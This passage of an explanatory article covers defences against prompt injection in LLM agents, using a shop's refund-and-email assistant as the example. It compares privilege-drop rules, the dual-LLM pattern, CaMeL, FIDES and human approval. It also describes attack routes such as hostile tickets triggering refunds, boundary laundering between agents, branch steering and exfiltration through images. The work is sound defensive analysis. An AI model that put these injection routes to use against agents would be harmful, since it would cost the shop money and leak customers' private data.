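A stranger has no permission to act on O'Brien's orders, so the refund tool is removed from O'Brien's chat when the model reads a stranger's ticket. Reading O'Brien's own delivery note doesn't remove any tools.

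The three rules give different verdicts on some designs:

| What the shop's model can do | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read O'Brien's address and a stranger's ticket, and email anyone | Unsafe | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Read public reviews and take products off sale | No objection | No objection, if the catalogue isn't a sensitive system | Forbidden |
| Read O'Brien's address and a stranger's ticket, but only answer O'Brien | No objection | No objection | Forbidden, since the stranger may not see the address |
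| Read only O'Brien's messages and orders, and refund those orders | No objection | Needs approval, if the shop distrusts customers' text | Allowed, within O'Brien's permissions |

The privilege-drop rule fits the shop best, because the shop knows who wrote each ticket. The rule restricts strangers but lets customers act on their own orders. However, code has to define what O'Brien may do, including the 30-day limit. The rule is also harder to apply to a web page with an unknown author, or to a help article that staff and a supplier wrote together.

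### Separating the planner from the reader

A shop that follows these rules still needs a way to use tickets that its most privileged model must not read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for this and discuss how they would work in ten applications. The comparison rests on argument and not on benchmark scores. In the shop, the patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | In the shop | What hostile text could still do |
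|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result | A customer's message could make it pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any ticket | A ticket could change the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and answers yes or no, and code counts the answers | A ticket could change its own answer |
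| Dual LLM | A planner uses tickets only by name, and a reader without tools processes the text | A ticket could distort the reader's summary |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a short program that calls the tools and the reader | A ticket could distort the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes O'Brien's message after turning it into a query, before a model words the answer | A message could affect the query but not the wording |

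Map-reduce sounds robust, but anyone who files five tickets about cracked kettles gets five votes.

One of the ten applications is a support chatbot for a furniture retailer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the retrieved text fairly safe because the retailer's own staff wrote it, and explicitly leave out product reviews. They worry mainly about the customer's message, so they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They also consider a filter that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but a customer could get past it by combining a furniture question with another request. The shop's archive is full of text written by customers, so the shop also needs protection from its tickets.

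### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which takes the code-then-execute pattern furthest. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) considered it a break from two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

In CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a program in the language Python. If O'Brien asked for an email about how the shop usually handles cracked kettles, the program might be:

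```
tickets = search_tickets("kettle arrived cracked")
summary = reader("How did staff settle these?", tickets)
send_email(to=account_address, body=summary)
```

The `reader` is a second model with no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from, including that `summary` depends on the tickets. Before each tool call, it checks the values against security policies, such as a ban on emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

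A hostile ticket can make the summary false, but it can't add a refund, because the program contains no refund call. The policies deal with the separate danger that a permitted call may carry the wrong data.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in October on teams of agents, where one agent passes parts of a job to others. The tests used no security policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed program alone. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. These attacks came from a fixed list, and attackers who refine their attempts succeed much more often. For the newest models, CaMeL's main benefit is therefore a limit that still holds against better attacks.

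All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. Suppose the shop had a separate email agent. The main agent might send it the message "email this summary to O'Brien", followed by text from a ticket. The email agent's planner would treat the whole message as its user's request, including any instruction in the ticket. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and prove that it can happen in almost any such team of agents even if each agent is secure alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe more generally that separate defences rarely combine well.

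The repair, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. When one agent calls another, it passes the instruction in one argument and any retrieved text in a second, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this design, none of the 4,745 attack cases succeeded.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. If a search revealed that the task needed another step, the program could not add one. Sometimes an agent returned data for the wrong dates, and the program continued without detecting the error.

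Tasks that require frequent changes of plan are harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026) contains 60 open-ended tasks, averaging 7.1 steps each, and 560 injection cases. All the tasks require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. *ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, attributes this to restricting tools too early, which can block a call that turns out to be necessary.

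A program can also contain a branch, such as "refund if staff usually do, otherwise ask staff". A false ticket can then trigger the refund without adding a new call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer, where a fake button can mislead the model reading the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that trusted planning alone doesn't prevent the attack and proposes extra constraints on each branch.

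CaMeL's interpreter has a related gap. When an untrusted answer determines which lines of code run, a variable set by those lines may keep its "trusted" label. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same gap, so its perfect score depends partly on the tests not exploiting that gap.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose its calls one at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, and ordinary code checks them before each call.

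The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the model combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result:

```
O'Brien's order           {O'Brien, staff}
neighbour's ticket        {neighbour, staff}
answer drawn from both    {staff}
```

With these labels, the shop's code could stop the assistant from repeating the neighbour's complaint to O'Brien. The code would have to check replies as well as tool calls, because FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default.

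FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, because the model would lose access to its important tools if the text entered the context window directly. The model can query an isolated reader about the text and restrict the reply to, for example, yes or no. A policy may then allow an important action, since a single yes can't carry a new instruction. This is reasonable for adding a meeting to a calendar but risky for the shop, where an attacker seeking a refund on an old kettle needs only a yes to "did staff agree to this refund?"

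Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

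On tasks without an attack, the average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% with an ordinary agent that had to obey the same policies. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are old, and completion rates would probably fall less with newer ones.

The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successes. Costa and colleagues removed them after checking them by hand. They did not count an attack that only changed some text, or one whose action the policies allowed. A shop might still consider an attack successful if it caused the system to email customers false information.

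### Who writes the policies

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (October 2026) describes another system, CoDA, and reports that no attack on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. However, the testers supplied what they call oracle policies, which already match each task. A company has to write its own policies, and a mistake could block honest customers or let an attack through.

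The shop has only four tools, so its policies would be short, but a company with hundreds of tools would have much more work. Microsoft has built a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For every tool, someone must specify the format of its results, write a function that passes on the labels, and write or choose a policy.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes its limits. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's results as trusted and public. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the opposite, and Microsoft asks developers whether it should switch. Once untrusted text enters the context window, the software also treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

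Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's MCP server and for Copilot CLI, a coding agent. This support is experimental too, and Copilot CLI doesn't yet enforce policies for all of GitHub's tools or for other companies' servers. GitHub's server labels material from private repositories as trusted. This would help against outsiders but not against a colleague who hides instructions in a private repository. If the labels also listed who may read the material, they could at least stop the agent from posting a confidential page where that colleague could read it.

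### Asking a person

Nearly all of these designs fall back on human approval when a rule blocks something useful. Approval works best when the person expects the action and can easily spot anything wrong with it. If O'Brien has just asked for an email to the courier, reading the draft takes a few seconds. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even then, an attacker could hide stolen data in invisible characters. Reviewing a draft is also much harder through a voice assistant.

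The shop has to decide who approves what. O'Brien can protect O'Brien's own address by checking an email, but a customer who wants an undeserved refund will happily approve it. Staff must therefore review refunds. Suppose 5% of the shop's 100,000 monthly chats include a refund request and each review takes two minutes:

```
100,000 × 5% × 2 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours a month
```

That is roughly one full-time job, and the reviewer may start approving requests out of fatigue, a risk OWASP's agent guide describes. Microsoft adds that requiring constant approval takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful.

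OWASP's remedy of automating low-risk decisions suits the shop, since a £34 refund on a £34 order from last week needs no review if the order belongs to the customer. For other refunds, the screen should show why review is needed. Microsoft suggests naming the source of the untrusted text, or the people who would gain access to the data. For example, "A ticket from another customer may have influenced this refund" is more useful than "Approve refund?"

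### The shop's new diagram

The shop can now redraw its assistant with a few checks in ordinary code. Double bars again mark trust boundaries:

```
customer's message ──╫──┐             ┌──> CHECK 1 ──╫──> read order
help article       ──╫──┤             ├──────────────╫──> search tickets
order record       ──╫──┼──> model ─╫─┼──> CHECK 2 ──╫──> issue refund
past ticket        ──╫──┘             └──> CHECK 3 ──╫──> send email

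CHECK 1: the order belongs to the signed-in customer
CHECK 2: the order belongs to the customer and is under 30 days old;
         all refunds on it add up to no more than the payment;
         the model has read no past ticket during this request
CHECK 3: the recipient is the address on the customer's account
```

Code can fill in the recipient, so the model never supplies one. The assistant has no tool for changing the account's address, so it can't get around the check that way.

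If the chat history still contains the ticket or a summary of it when O'Brien sends another message, that text could influence the next request. The orchestrator must then either keep the refund tool switched off or start a fresh context window that contains only O'Brien's messages and the order.

The original design had 16 possible routes from a text to a tool. The new one has 15:

| Tool | Routes before | Routes now | The worst a hostile text can now do through the tool |
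|---|---|---|---|
| Read order | 4 | 4 | Bring O'Brien's other orders into the chat |
| Search tickets | 4 | 4 | Bring other customers' tickets into the chat |
| Issue refund | 4 | 3 | Refund O'Brien's own recent order, up to the price paid |
| Send email | 4 | 4 | Send O'Brien a false message or another customer's complaint |

The total hardly changes, but an attacker can do much less through the routes. A stranger could previously use a ticket to refund any order and email O'Brien's address to anyone, but now can do neither. The total is a crude measure and doesn't reflect most of this improvement.

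Adopting CaMeL would instead reduce the number of routes through which a text can influence which calls the program contains. Only O'Brien's message would have that influence, leaving 1 × 4 = 4 routes. The other texts could still affect the values in a call or the choice between branches.

The checks on the diagram don't cover two of the remaining dangers. The chat page must not load images from other websites, or the model's answer could carry O'Brien's address out without using the email tool. The ticket search can also still return a neighbour's complaint. Reader labels would prevent this, as would replacing the archive with anonymous notes written by staff. Reading those notes wouldn't require removing the refund tool, so the assistant could again consult past decisions before paying a refund. There is still a path from the help article to the refund tool, which is acceptable only if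 staff check what suppliers contribute.

The checks also can't stop a wrong decision that breaks no rule, such as refunding O'Brien's new toaster to make up for the old kettle. Making O'Brien click on the item first would prevent the model's mistake, but it wouldn't stop a customer who is willing to claim for the toaster. The shop's old refund form couldn't stop that either.

### When untrusted text must decide the next step

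Sometimes the user wants the model to act on what it reads. In Costa and colleagues' banking tests, many tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of those actions, as its policies required, and therefore failed the tasks. Costa and colleagues classified a task as data-dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the agent finds. This applied to 44% of the banking tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

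A shop manager who asks the assistant to deal with today's tickets has the same problem. The tickets have to influence what the assistant does, and the manager's token can refund every customer's orders. The privilege-drop rule suggests having the orchestrator open a fresh session for each ticket, with only the permissions of the customer who wrote it. A ticket from customer 77 can then lead to a refund for customer 77, subject to the usual checks, but can't affect anyone else's order.

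This works because the customer already has the right to ask for the refund. It doesn't work when the courier emails to propose collecting 40 broken kettles from the warehouse on Thursday. The courier has no authority over the warehouse, but the manager may want the assistant to agree. If the shop deals with the courier every week, a programmer could write a narrow tool that books a collection within fixed hours. For an unusual request, the manager would have to read the email.
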